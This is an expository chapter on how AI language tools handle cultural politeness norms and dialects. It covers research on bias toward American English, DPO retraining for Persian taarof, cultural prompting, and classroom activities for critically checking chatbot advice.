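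Research on English as a lingua franca, meaning English used between people with different first languages, starts from who learners talk to. *Global Englishes and the Native Speaker Standard in EAL Classrooms* (Fairbairn, 2026) cites an estimate that about three quarters of the world's 1.5 billion English speakers learned it as an additional language. This estimate doesn't show that most conversations in English involve no native speaker, as supporters of this approach often claim. The share would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, if speakers paired off at random, but native speakers talk mostly to their neighbours. A teacher can more usefully ask whom her own students will talk to, since a Brazilian engineer who has to turn down a Korean supplier gains little from knowing how people do it in Chicago.

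Taguchi and Ishihara (2018), in *The Pragmatics of English as a Lingua Franca*, propose judging pragmatic competence by how skilfully speakers use communication strategies and negotiate their identities. They want teachers to stop relying solely on idealized native speakers as models of politeness. Ishihara (2025), in *Criticality and Creativity in L2 Pragmatics*, goes further and says the native-speaker model "may not be desirable, relevant, or achievable".

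This position leaves a developer without a fixed standard. The Brazilian and the Korean do not share a community with settled rules for refusing, and they may work out an acceptable way as they talk. A tool could instead check whether the other person understood the refusal and whether the two remained on good terms. By that standard, the chatbot in Waring's recordings that praised *La Bohème* when the learner had said *Moby Dick* is a poor conversation partner, even if its English sounds native.

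The argument also depends on the language. Someone learning Javanese will probably use it mostly with Javanese people, so native speakers' expectations should count for more in Javanese than in English.

### Knowing a norm and declining to follow it

A learner may understand a norm and choose not to follow it, which linguists call pragmatic resistance. Ishihara describes learners of Japanese who avoided forms they considered feminine because they wanted to sound like themselves or be taken seriously. The linguist Troy McConachy, an Australian surfer when he was learning Japanese, avoided *watashi*, a standard word for "I", because it seemed stiff and uncool. In a research synthesis, Gomez-Laich concludes that whether learners adopt second-language norms sometimes depends on whether the norms fit their self-image and first-language cultural identity.

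Supporters of learner choice still want teachers to teach norms. Ishihara treats following the community's norms as a reasonable default and says that multilingual speakers may decide not to mix languages in a job interview, to avoid being marginalised. But she opposes imposing those norms. Teaching norms without imposing them requires separating what learners know from what they do. An ordinary discourse completion task (DCT) cannot do that, because a learner who omits an apology on purpose gets the same mark as one who didn't know that people expected it.

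Letting learners choose which norms to follow has limits. Someone who receives a blunt refusal usually can't tell that the learner chose to be blunt. A learner whose visa depends on her employer also has less freedom to be unconventional than a tourist. And she can only decline a norm if someone has described it to her accurately, which a chatbot hasn't done if it tells her that Japanese women always speak in soft, deferential phrases.

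### How models treat varieties of English

The lingua franca and learner-choice positions both need a tool that can handle more than one kind of English. In an early test, GPT-3.5 did poorly with most varieties. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave it about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies contained 78% as many American features as the American messages, and 72% as many British features as the British ones. The figures were 10% to 16% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and 2% to 4% for African American, Irish, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English.

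A model that always wrote standard American English would also score well on the American measure, so that figure does not show that GPT-3.5 adapted to Americans. The British figure is high largely because most of the features retained in the replies are also grammatical in American English. Spelling distinguishes British from American English more clearly. About 45% of the British messages contained distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did.

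Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. On average, they rated replies to messages in the other eight varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to standard American and British messages, but also 10% more respectful. However, the American and British messages came from Reddit, while the Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan, Irish and Jamaican ones were personal letters, so some of the gap may come from differences in topic and formality.

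When GPT-3.5 was asked to match the writer's style, its replies showed about 9% more stereotyping. GPT-4 understood the messages better and sounded warmer, but its imitations showed 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

Those models are long out of date. Later studies have tested newer ones and controlled the content better. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 African American English sentences from Twitter, each paired with a standard American equivalent, and added versions with the same meaning in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open models to judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and measured how probable each model found adjectives such as "reliable" or "messy":

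q = score(adjective, given the variety) − score(adjective, given standard American English)

A positive q for a negative adjective means that the model associates the adjective more with that variety than with standard American English. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives. Standard Nigerian English, the variety used in educated and formal settings, fared better than American English when the writer was a prospective tenant but worse as the relationship became more personal. An AI model generated the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the results partly reflect how that model writes Nigerian English.

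That idea may be inaccurate. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to put an academic article's abstract into Nigerian English. It produced something close to Pidgin, beginning "People wey dey do research", whereas a Nigerian academic would write the abstract in standard Nigerian English. Her co-author Christian Mair says that American English is the only dominant standard left in formal AI writing, and that AI can't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

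Mair describes the default fairly, but models can move away from it. Nayeem and Rafiei's classifier rated 79% of GPT-4o's formal answers as American, and 45% when the model was asked for British English. Newer models also have trouble with less documented varieties. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify or produce varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English.

One intuitive rule is that a model should answer people in their own variety. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever tested two 2025 models on 100 excerpts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, detected five grammatical features of African American English very well. But when the models had to write the next turn, they used these features less than the human speakers did, and Gemini with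 reasoning used them least.

Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers want. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably the more features of the variety the chatbots used. In another study it cites, African American users felt alienated both when a writing tool failed to recognise their English and when it tried to imitate it. A tutor could understand a learner's variety, and refrain from correcting it, without imitating it.

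### The objection from essentialism

All of this assumes that a tool can describe a community's norms. Critics of essentialism, which here means treating a nation as having one fixed way of behaving, doubt that a tool can do this without stereotyping. In *Working with ChatGPT*, Holliday (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT to describe an intercultural encounter at a British university. The output described three fictional students. James, from Manchester, jokes about the assignment and prefers to work spontaneously, close to the deadline. Mei, from China, sits upright, smiles politely at the joke and wants a detailed outline. Ahmed, from Egypt, looks from one to the other and suggests dividing up the tasks.

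Holliday recognised the old contrast between individualistic Westerners and group-minded Easterners. When he asked for an analysis, ChatGPT explained the scene using Edward Hall's distinction between direct and indirect cultures and Geert Hofstede's ratings of national cultures. He asked why it had chosen these, and it replied that they offer "clear, easy-to-apply categories" and are typical of early university work. Holliday then asked for the approach of Suresh Canagarajah, who studies how multilingual people adapt to each other. ChatGPT rewrote the scene without national types and had the students adjust their language and pace to one another.

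This evidence comes from one researcher's conversations with one chatbot, and asking for an "intercultural encounter" encourages a story about cultural difference. ChatGPT's explanations of its own choices are also weak evidence of what caused them. But a learner who asks an app how Chinese people refuse is making a similar request, and she is less likely than Holliday to challenge the answer.

In another conversation, ChatGPT described an Iranian woman who was uneasy when a British doctor asked direct questions about her cough, because in Iran she might have had tea and small talk first. Holliday, who had seen a doctor in Iran about a cough, had never known Iranian women or doctors to be indirect. His experience need not contradict the research on taarof, in which models were too direct for Iranians, because the two concern different situations. Iranians may refuse a colleague's offer of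 lunch out of politeness and still tell a doctor exactly how long they have been coughing. Instructing a model only that "Iranians are indirect" would therefore improve its handling of the lunch offer but worsen its handling of the doctor's visit.

The same thing can happen with an instruction such as "be polite in the Japanese way". If a developer adds it because an app's Japanese refusals sound American, the app may start using long apologies and vague hints in every refusal. These might suit a client, but they would sound strange to a classmate who has suggested lunch. The developer would then have replaced an American bias with a stereotype of Japan, and a tester who expects the Japanese to be formal may well count this as an improvement.

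Learners have run into this problem without AI. McConachy and Fujino (2021), in *Negotiating politeness practices in L2 Japanese*, describe a study by Iwasaki of four English-speaking learners of Japanese. The learners were surprised to hear people their own age routinely using forms they had been told to avoid as impolite. Among friends, these forms showed closeness.

Research on pragmatics contains national generalisations too. Griswold (2018), in *Contrasting pragmatic elements*, suggests that white lies come more automatically in Japan because Japanese society values harmony and saving face above stating the truth objectively. This may be true on average, but it doesn't tell a learner whether to make up an excuse for her best friend. A model trained on many such statements could learn the generalisation better than it learns how people actually behave.

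Jones argues in *Culture machines* that the mathematics behind language models will always make them prone to stereotyping, however diverse their training data, and that safeguards against stereotypes can remove culture from the answers altogether. "Always" seems too strong, since a model can learn different patterns for different situations if its training text distinguishes them. But a national label alone gives the model little information about the situation, and the label itself can do harm. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) found that telling models that someone spoke a dialect increased their bias more than showing them text in the dialect.

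A teacher might reply that beginners need simple rules first. Somebody in her second week of Japanese can't weigh age, rank, friendship and region before every sentence, and the rule "use the polite verb endings" will keep her out of most trouble. Being too formal with a classmate is usually a smaller mistake than being too casual with a professor. Iwasaki's learners also recovered from their initial disillusionment, and the surprise pushed them towards a more accurate picture.

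Holliday rejects this reasoning, comparing it to teaching first-year students racist and sexist ideas because they are easier and leaving the criticism for later years. The comparison is fair for "Chinese people avoid disagreement" but not for a rule about verb endings, which makes no claim about anyone's character. A rule for beginners can also be simple without generalizing about a nation. "Use these endings with your teacher, and listen to what your classmates use with each other" is almost as simple as "Japanese people are formal", and the learner won't have to unlearn it. Ishihara similarly wants teachers to cover pragmatics from the first day and link each form to a situation, but warns them not to reduce a culture to its dominant features.

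### What each position asks of a tool that teaches refusals

Imagine that a colleague invites a learner to dinner and she types, "No, I can't. I have an exam." The three positions call for different data and different feedback:

| Position | What the developer needs | What the tool does with her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Native-speaker norms | Refusals by a named group, such as office workers in Manchester, to people of different rank and closeness | Tells her if that group would find it blunt, and suggests wording they use |
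| Lingua franca | Conversations between L2 speakers, including how they sort out misunderstandings | Checks that the colleague would understand it and not take offence, and leaves clear but unusual wording alone |
| Learner choice | Reactions to the same refusal from several kinds of listener | Explains how each might react, asks what impression she wants to make, and accepts her answer |

To meet the essentialism objection, each version would also have to specify the relationship and setting its advice applies to, not just the country, and show that people in the same office refuse in different ways. The Manchester version would have to give several acceptable refusals and indicate roughly how common each is.

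Teaching native-speaker norms is hardest to reconcile with letting learners choose their own when the tool gives a mark. A tool built on native-speaker norms can score how closely a learner's refusal matches the way native speakers refuse. But if she is entitled to choose how she refuses, she shouldn't lose marks for departing from those norms. The tool would have to test her understanding instead, for example by asking her to predict how a colleague will take the refusal. If she correctly predicts that he will find it curt and sends it anyway, she should get full marks.

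## Reducing bias by retraining and by prompting

After deciding whose norms a tool should teach, a developer can retrain the model to follow them, or leave the model unchanged and put better instructions or more information in the prompt. Few learners can retrain a model, but anyone who can type into a chatbot can change the prompt.

### Learning from good replies, and from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies, using the same word-by-word penalty as pretraining. The training data includes no bad replies, so the model gets no direct signal about which part of a good reply matters.

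Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on bad replies as well as good ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Each example contains a situation, a preferred reply and a rejected one. In the example below, the preferred reply is based on one that Sadr and colleagues collected from a model after retraining, and the rejected reply on one from before. A student and a professor arrive at a meeting in Iran, and the professor points to the better chair and invites the student to sit.

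- Preferred: "No, no, professor, you're too kind. You should sit first."
- Rejected: "Thank you, professor."

Both replies are polite. A model that saw only the preferred one might learn to flatter professors, but the pair makes it clearer that the student should not simply take the chair. Training then works like this:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually as it was after supervised fine-tuning.
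2. For each reply, the training program divides the probability the model now gives it by the probability the frozen copy gives it. A ratio above 1 means that training has made the reply more likely.
3. The program computes a loss, which is small when the preferred reply's ratio is well above the rejected reply's.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Pairs that the model still gets badly wrong have the most influence.

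In symbols, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one, π is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

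At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The part in square brackets is then log 100, or about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.49. The loss depends only on the preferred reply's ratio divided by the rejected one's, so it would be the same if the preferred reply became half as likely and the rejected one 200 times less likely. The model would then more often give some third reply that nobody had checked.

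### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B once with each method. They used 345 of the TaarofBench scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept variations on the same scenario in the same set so that the test scenarios would be new to the model. The replies in the 532 labelled training examples came from the five models they had already tested and from GPT-4, with manual filtering. They also tried few-shot prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and puts worked examples in the prompt. They used 12 examples, one for each topic, such as gifts or compliments.

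| Replies that met the expectation (%) | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before retraining | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| After DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 |

The paper's summary gives the gains as 21.8% and 42.3%, but these are percentage points. DPO more than doubled the score, bringing it close to the 81.8% that native speakers achieved on their own sample of scenarios.

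The percentages fit a test set with 78 scenarios that call for taarof and 27 that do not. On that count, few-shot prompting with 12 examples got 45 scenarios right, supervised fine-tuning got 46, and DPO got 62. Few-shot prompting therefore clearly lagged only behind DPO, although Sadr and colleagues describe it as lagging behind both kinds of retraining.

It is less certain that DPO is the better retraining method, because the supervised run went through the data ten times and the DPO run only three. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama scored 93.5% on the taarof scenarios it had trained on but 59.0% on new ones, so it had probably memorised many replies and might have done better with fewer passes.

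A model could also raise its taarof score by refusing everything, but the ordinary scenarios show no sign of this. Llama got 17 of the 27 right before retraining, 21 after supervised fine-tuning and 19 after DPO. That is a small sample, but DPO also left the score almost unchanged on the larger set of ordinary training scenarios, at 85.7% compared with 86.6% before. However, all these scenarios were set in Iran, so we don't know whether the retrained model would also turn down coffee from a colleague in Manchester. This matters if an app uses one model to teach several languages.

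The test scenes were new, but they involved the same kinds of taarof as the training scenes, so the result does not show that the model could handle a custom it had never seen. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also marked the test, and it accepted some strange answers. In one scenario, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema. The DPO model correctly insisted on paying, but explained that she was "a guest in our home". It still missed some subtler cases. When a professor invited a student to dinner, the model, playing the student, asked at length whether the professor could cater for a special diet. The request was full of hedges, but taarof requires the student not to mention the diet at first.

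Sadr and colleagues did not check whether Llama had become worse at anything else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *NORMCRAFT* by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on good replies to cultural scenarios and then giving it 2,315 multiple-choice questions in social studies. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 83.5%. Some of that drop may be due to format, since the fine-tuning used only open-ended answers and a program extracted the model's choices automatically. Even so, a tutor that can no longer follow instructions about format would be a nuisance, and a developer who retrains a model for politeness should retest its grammar explanations.

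### Models built for a region

A more ambitious approach is to build or adapt a model for one language or region. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes several such projects. Maritaca AI in Brazil adapts open models to Portuguese and to Brazilian customs. BharatGen, an Indian government initiative, released Param 1, a model built from scratch with 25% of its training data in Indian languages. The usual share in large mainstream models is about 0.01%, according to the article. Local people have some control over a model built this way, but many communities lack the money and data for such a project, and people can disagree about who should run the model and what it should contain.

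More local text seems to help with facts. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge in many languages, includes a small experiment with French-oriented models whose results fit this idea. But Dorna, the version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian, did no better than Llama itself on taarof, which is a matter of politeness rather than fact. Dorna's makers were not trying to teach it taarof, whereas Sadr and colleagues obtained a large improvement with a few hundred examples chosen for that purpose. For a developer who wants a better Persian tutor, the choice of examples therefore probably matters more than the amount of Persian. Local text also brings its own biases, such as Hindi Wikipedia's sparing use of respectful forms for women.

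Regional models can also teach a foreign language to people in the region. *Analyzing culturally grounded AI outputs in teaching English pragmatics* (2026) examines HUMAIN Chat, an AI system designed primarily for Arabic, as a source of English lessons for Arabic speakers. The researchers analysed 40 of its dialogues and explanations from academic, social and personal situations. The English was consistently indirect and polite, though too formal in a few informal situations, and the explanations drew on Arab ideas about respect, relationships and hierarchy. The researchers conclude that such systems can be useful for teaching pragmatics.

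That conclusion goes further than 40 outputs can support, because the study didn't measure learning. It also didn't compare HUMAIN with a general chatbot. Zhao and Hawkins found that ordinary models hedge a great deal in English as well, so the indirectness may have nothing to do with HUMAIN's Arabic training.

The explanations are the more promising part. An Arabic-speaking student may well understand faster why a British lecturer signs emails with his first name if the tool compares this with how people show respect at home. But if the same ideas about hierarchy also shape the sample dialogues, the student will learn English words with Arab social habits, the reverse of the problem with the Italian tutor that sounded American. Researchers could test for this by asking English speakers to judge the dialogues and Arabic speakers to judge the explanations.

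### Naming a culture in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model which culture, role or community to answer from. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers asked five generations of GPT, up to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys on matters such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. They first asked the models to answer as an average human being, and then as an average human being born and living in a particular country, for 107 countries and territories. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map of values alongside those of real people.

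When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where GPT-4o's answers had already been close to the real ones. The results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar to Finland's. The match also worsened for Taiwan, although GPT-4o had not been close to it before, so we can't assume that naming the country helps even when a country is far from the default.

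Later studies found much the same with other models:

- Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models, and naming the country still helped. They also had software search automatically for prompts that brought the answers closer to the survey data. These usually beat the handwritten prompt, but not always.
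- *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries. Cultural prompting improved the overall match for seven of the models, but the match with Iran became about 3.5% worse.
- *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with American and Chinese values. Cultural prompts in English reduced the distance by 18.7%, while those in Chinese reduced it by only 4.9%.

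All of this concerns opinions, and a model can give a Japanese person's answer about respect for authority and still write a blunt email to a Japanese boss. Automatic searches for better prompts could in principle work for politeness too, but the software needs a score to optimize. If a developer used a general politeness classifier, such as the one that rated Llama's eager acceptance of an Iranian colleague's lunch as polite, the search would find prompts that produce more replies like that. Comparing replies with refusals collected from the target community would be a better way to score them.

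*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers a topic closer to manners and tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models made societies look more alike than they are. In 16 societies, writing the prompt in the local language instead of English removed between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. Claude improved most, and its answers then varied about 82% as much between societies as people's do. But the differences it gave often did not match the real ones, with a correlation of only 0.29. If a learner switches languages and gets a noticeably different answer, the difference does not prove that the new answer is right.

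### Three prompts for a translated email

Tenzer and colleagues tested prompting on workplace emails. American employees of a technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request for a two-day extension, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese using each of three prompts.

- The first only asked for a translation.
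- The second gave the model the role of a bilingual translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. It explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The third added a paragraph of rules, such as using the supervisor's family name and job title, opening and closing with set phrases, and avoiding direct refusals.

A linguist and a Japanese assistant then analysed the wording. With the first prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific such as *-san*. With the second, it switched to the family name, and with the third, it also used the job title. The English emails thanked the supervisor in advance for agreeing, which the linguist considered too assertive for Japanese. Only the first set of translations kept this expression of thanks. The directness of the translations hardly changed between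 prompts.

Fifty native speakers of Japanese, recruited online, rated all 15 translations on a seven-point scale without seeing the English.

| Average rating out of 7 | Translation only | Reader and tone | Reader, tone and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to do what the email asks | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts did significantly better than the first on appropriateness, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Only the prompt with rules did significantly better than the first on willingness to comply. The improvements are modest because the plain translations were already fairly acceptable to these readers. Tenzer and colleagues infer that a user can get most of the benefit by adding one line about the reader's culture. But their second prompt was longer than that and also asked for politeness, so the study can't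 show whether the information about the reader, the request for politeness or the translator's role made the difference.

The English request says the extension is necessary because a colleague has not updated a dashboard. With the third prompt, the Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Self-criticism of this kind softens a request in Japanese, and the supervisor may have liked it. But the addition should worry anyone who can't read the translation, because the writer had not admitted to any such failure and might first learn of the apparent admission in a dispute about the delay.

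The paragraph of rules also describes Japan as collectivist and hierarchical, the kind of national generalisation that critics of essentialism object to. This description did no visible harm here because every email was from a subordinate to a boss.

### A better prompt for an extension request

A learner can use these findings without any technical knowledge. Suppose a student in Manchester has written to her lecturer, "I need more time for my essay. Give me until Friday." She might paste it into a chatbot with this prompt:

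> Make this email more polite.

The model now has to guess who is writing to whom, and where. When a prompt gives no culture, models usually fall back on a few familiar ones. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33% of such answers matched the United States best and another 27% matched Britain. Here is a fuller prompt:

> I'm a master's student at a university in Manchester, writing to the lecturer who will mark my essay. We've spoken twice, and he signs his emails "Tom". The essay is due tomorrow. I've been ill and would like two more days, but he doesn't have to agree. Use everyday British English. Change only what you need to, and don't add facts, excuses or admissions. Give me two versions, one more formal than the other, and tell me how he might react to each. If something is missing that would change the wording, ask me one question first.

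| Addition | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Student, and lecturer who marks the essay | Gives the roles and the lecturer's power over her (P in Brown and Levinson's formula) |
| "We've spoken twice" | Gives the social distance (D) |
| Two more days, due tomorrow, he can refuse | Gives the size of the imposition (R), so that the model neither grovels nor assumes a yes |
| "He signs his emails 'Tom'" | Shows how this lecturer behaves, which is better evidence than a generalisation about the British |
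| Manchester, everyday British English | Sets the place and variety, which the model would otherwise guess |
| Change little, add no facts | Keeps her own style and prevents invented confessions like the one in the Japanese email |
| Two versions with likely reactions | Leaves the choice to her and gives her something to learn from |
| One question if something is missing | Catches details she didn't know were important |

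Her nationality is not on the list, because mentioning it might tempt the model to write as people do in her own country.

No one has tested this prompt as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies. The best evidence for the last line comes from *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026), which compared three ways of having a model draft replies to messages in ten situations. One gave the model only the message and request, and another added a general instruction to consider the relationship, channel and tone. The third, the PragAlign method, separated known facts about the situation from assumptions, and asked the user one question if a missing fact could change the reply. Native speakers ranked the three replies from 1 (best) to 3.

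| Average rank | Message only | General instruction | PragAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Chinese speakers | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Three Japanese speakers | 1.87 | 2.17 | 1.97 |

The Chinese raters significantly preferred PragAlign to both alternatives, while the general instruction did not significantly improve on giving no instruction. The Japanese results showed no significant difference, but with three raters, only a very large effect was likely to be significant. When PragAlign included a question, the answer supplied a fact that the other two never had. This may explain much of its success, and it supports asking, since a reminder to consider the relationship is of little use when the model has no information about it.

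A student can write the fuller prompt only if she knows that power, distance and imposition matter and judges them correctly. If she believes that lecturers are obliged to grant extensions, as two of Nguyen's students believed about feedback, she will leave out "he doesn't have to agree" and get a more demanding email. Asking for a language variety by name only partly works, as Nayeem and Rafiei found with British English.

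### Looking up examples and norms

A developer could spare learners some of this work through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Real conversations would be the natural material for teaching politeness. If a learner wanted to refuse a dinner invitation from a colleague, the program could find ten refusals from similar situations in the target community and have the model base its advice on them. The learner would see how people differ instead of getting one national rule. There seems to be no published test of this for requests or refusals.

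The nearest evidence, from *NORMCRAFT*, is discouraging. Zhang, Li and colleagues searched written statements of cultural norms, not conversations, and added the three closest matches to the prompt of a small Qwen model. In one set of questions from people seeking advice, 81.3% of the model's unaided answers mentioned at least one relevant norm. With retrieval, the figure fell to 45.3% using keyword search and 50.1% using search by meaning. On the other two sets of questions, retrieval made little difference or made the results slightly worse. A statement can closely resemble a question without applying to it, and a small model may follow it anyway. *MSQA* also found that general web searches did not reliably fill gaps in cultural knowledge, and it recommends connecting models to authoritative local-language sources.

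Zhang, Li and colleagues had more success with a second model that writes out the norms relevant to each situation before the first model answers. They trained it on 1,290 examples in which people were about to act, followed a norm or broke one. On a set of questions about safety and culture, the share of answers that mentioned an expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. The second model was more than twice the size of the first and had already raised the share to 72.7% before any training, so most of the gain did not come from training. As with taarof, a few examples in the prompt helped a lot. When two people checked answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained second model with three examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one, at 75% against 73%.

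These questions were about which customs apply, such as what someone who asks about sunscreen in a conservative country should wear. Choosing between "Can I have more time?" and "I was wondering if I could have more time" is a different skill, so the method still needs to be tested on wording.

### Comparing costs and side effects

| Method | What it costs | Who can use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
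| Naming a country in the prompt | Almost nothing | Anyone with a chatbot | Stereotypes, and worse answers for some countries |
| Describing the situation in the prompt | A minute or two per message | Learners who know what to mention | Wrong or missing details |
| Examples in the prompt | A dozen good replies | Teachers, developers and some learners | Examples that suit one group or relationship only |
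| Retrieval | A searchable collection | Developers | Material that looks relevant but isn't |
| Fine-tuning or DPO | Hundreds of checked examples and some computing | Developers who can retrain the model | Loss of other skills, and norms applied in the wrong country |
| A regional model | Large text collections, computing and staff | Governments, companies and research groups | Fluent language without the norms |

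Computing is no longer the main expense in fine-tuning a small model. Sadr and colleagues trained their DPO model with free software, and researching and reviewing the examples took far more effort than the training. A developer who wanted to cover Javanese speech levels or Italian refusals would have to research and review new examples for each, and repeat some of that work as speech habits change.

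Prompts that name only a country tend to produce stereotypes. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examined stories that models had adapted to different nationalities and found that some of the cultural details matched known stereotypes. An app that builds role-plays from such prompts could give learners a Japanese colleague who bows constantly and never disagrees.

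Current models are not very good at filtering out such characters from another model's output. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested whether models could recognise American, Dutch and Chinese stereotypes. The models labelled too many statements as stereotypes for all three cultures and did not reliably take the culture into account. Such a filter might also remove accurate descriptions, such as the statement that Iranians often decline a first offer of tea.

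Retraining can also produce stereotypes if every example shows the same behaviour. TaarofBench includes ordinary scenarios in which the right answer is to accept, which may partly explain why Llama did not start refusing everything. A training set for Japanese refusals would similarly need some blunt refusals between friends.

None of the prompting methods helps a learner whose tool has nowhere to type instructions. A grammar checker, an email program that suggests the next few words, or an app with fixed lessons usually processes only her sentence. She can copy it into a general chatbot, but she will only do so if she already suspects a problem. Tenzer and colleagues suggest that tools offer a "culture-aware" switch, or profiles such as "Japanese workplace". These would be easy to use, but a profile tied to a country would treat a message to a close colleague like one to the head of the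 company. A menu for specifying who the reader is and how well the writer knows them would give the model more relevant information.

Developers of these tools can use prompting even where their customers can't, because the developers write the hidden instructions. For many, adding a dozen examples approved by native speakers to those instructions is a sensible first step. This costs far less than retraining, is easy to undo, and worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning in the taarof experiment.

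## Using AI tools in classrooms with students from many cultures

Language teachers can rarely retrain a model, and many use apps whose instructions to the model they can't see. But they can teach students to treat a tool's output as a claim to check. A class with several first languages is well suited to this because its students already differ in how they refuse, apologise or address a lecturer. If an AI tool presents one group's rule as universal, someone in the class will probably notice.

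### Grading ChatGPT on an apology

The University of Oregon's Center for Applied Second Language Studies publishes a short activity of this kind by Knight, in *Use Human Intelligences to Examine Artificial Intelligences*:

1. Students ask ChatGPT how to say "I'm sorry" in the language they are learning. In class, the teacher does this on a projected screen.
2. They find another source to check whether the phrase is accurate and how expert speakers use it. The university runs an online pragmatics repository for this purpose.
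3. They explore the source for five to ten minutes.
4. They discuss what people expect of someone who says sorry.
5. They give ChatGPT a grade from A to F and add to a running list of its benefits and limitations.
6. They write down the skills they used to get beyond ChatGPT's answer.

Knight chose "I'm sorry" partly because Spanish textbooks treat it superficially and many learners don't know when to use it. In the centre's own tests, ChatGPT also did not apologise in Spanish the way an expert speaker would, for minor or major offences. Knight does not name the version tested, and a current one may do better, so a teacher should try the question before the lesson.

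The question in step 1 is vague because it leaves out what the speaker has done and to whom. A teacher could have students ask again about two specific situations, such as stepping on a stranger's foot and missing a friend's wedding. If the answers become much better, the vague question was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the students have found a weakness in the model.

The repository covers 13 languages, including Nahuatl and Ichishkíin, though publishers restrict access to some of the research. Students should question this source too, because a study of apologies among undergraduates in one city may be a poor guide to how a shop assistant in another country apologises. It helps to note who the speakers were and when the researchers recorded them. Knight offers the activity as a lesson plan and reports no test of whether it works.

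### A lesson on refusals

Here is a fuller lesson for an invented class of 16 adults in Manchester whose first languages are Arabic, Japanese, Spanish and Vietnamese. Some evidence supports individual steps, but nobody has tested the whole lesson.

The students have to record two voice messages turning down a request to help set up a room on Saturday, giving a cousin's wedding as the reason. One message is to a lecturer and the other is to a close classmate. The favour is the same size in both, so differences between a student's two refusals should mostly reflect power and social distance.

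| Minutes | What students do |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Write both messages without AI, and note privately how they want to come across |
| 10–25 | Compare messages in groups with mixed first languages |
| 25–40 | Have a chatbot improve the messages, first with a bare request and then with the situation described |
| 40–55 | Listen to recorded refusals and note what each one contains |
| 55–75 | Keep, change or reject each of the chatbot's edits |
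| 75–90 | Say the result to a classmate who plays the lecturer and presses for a yes |

Students write before seeing the AI tool's version because it is hard to remember how they would have said something themselves once they have read a polished version. Their private note later helps them decide whether an edit changed what they meant.

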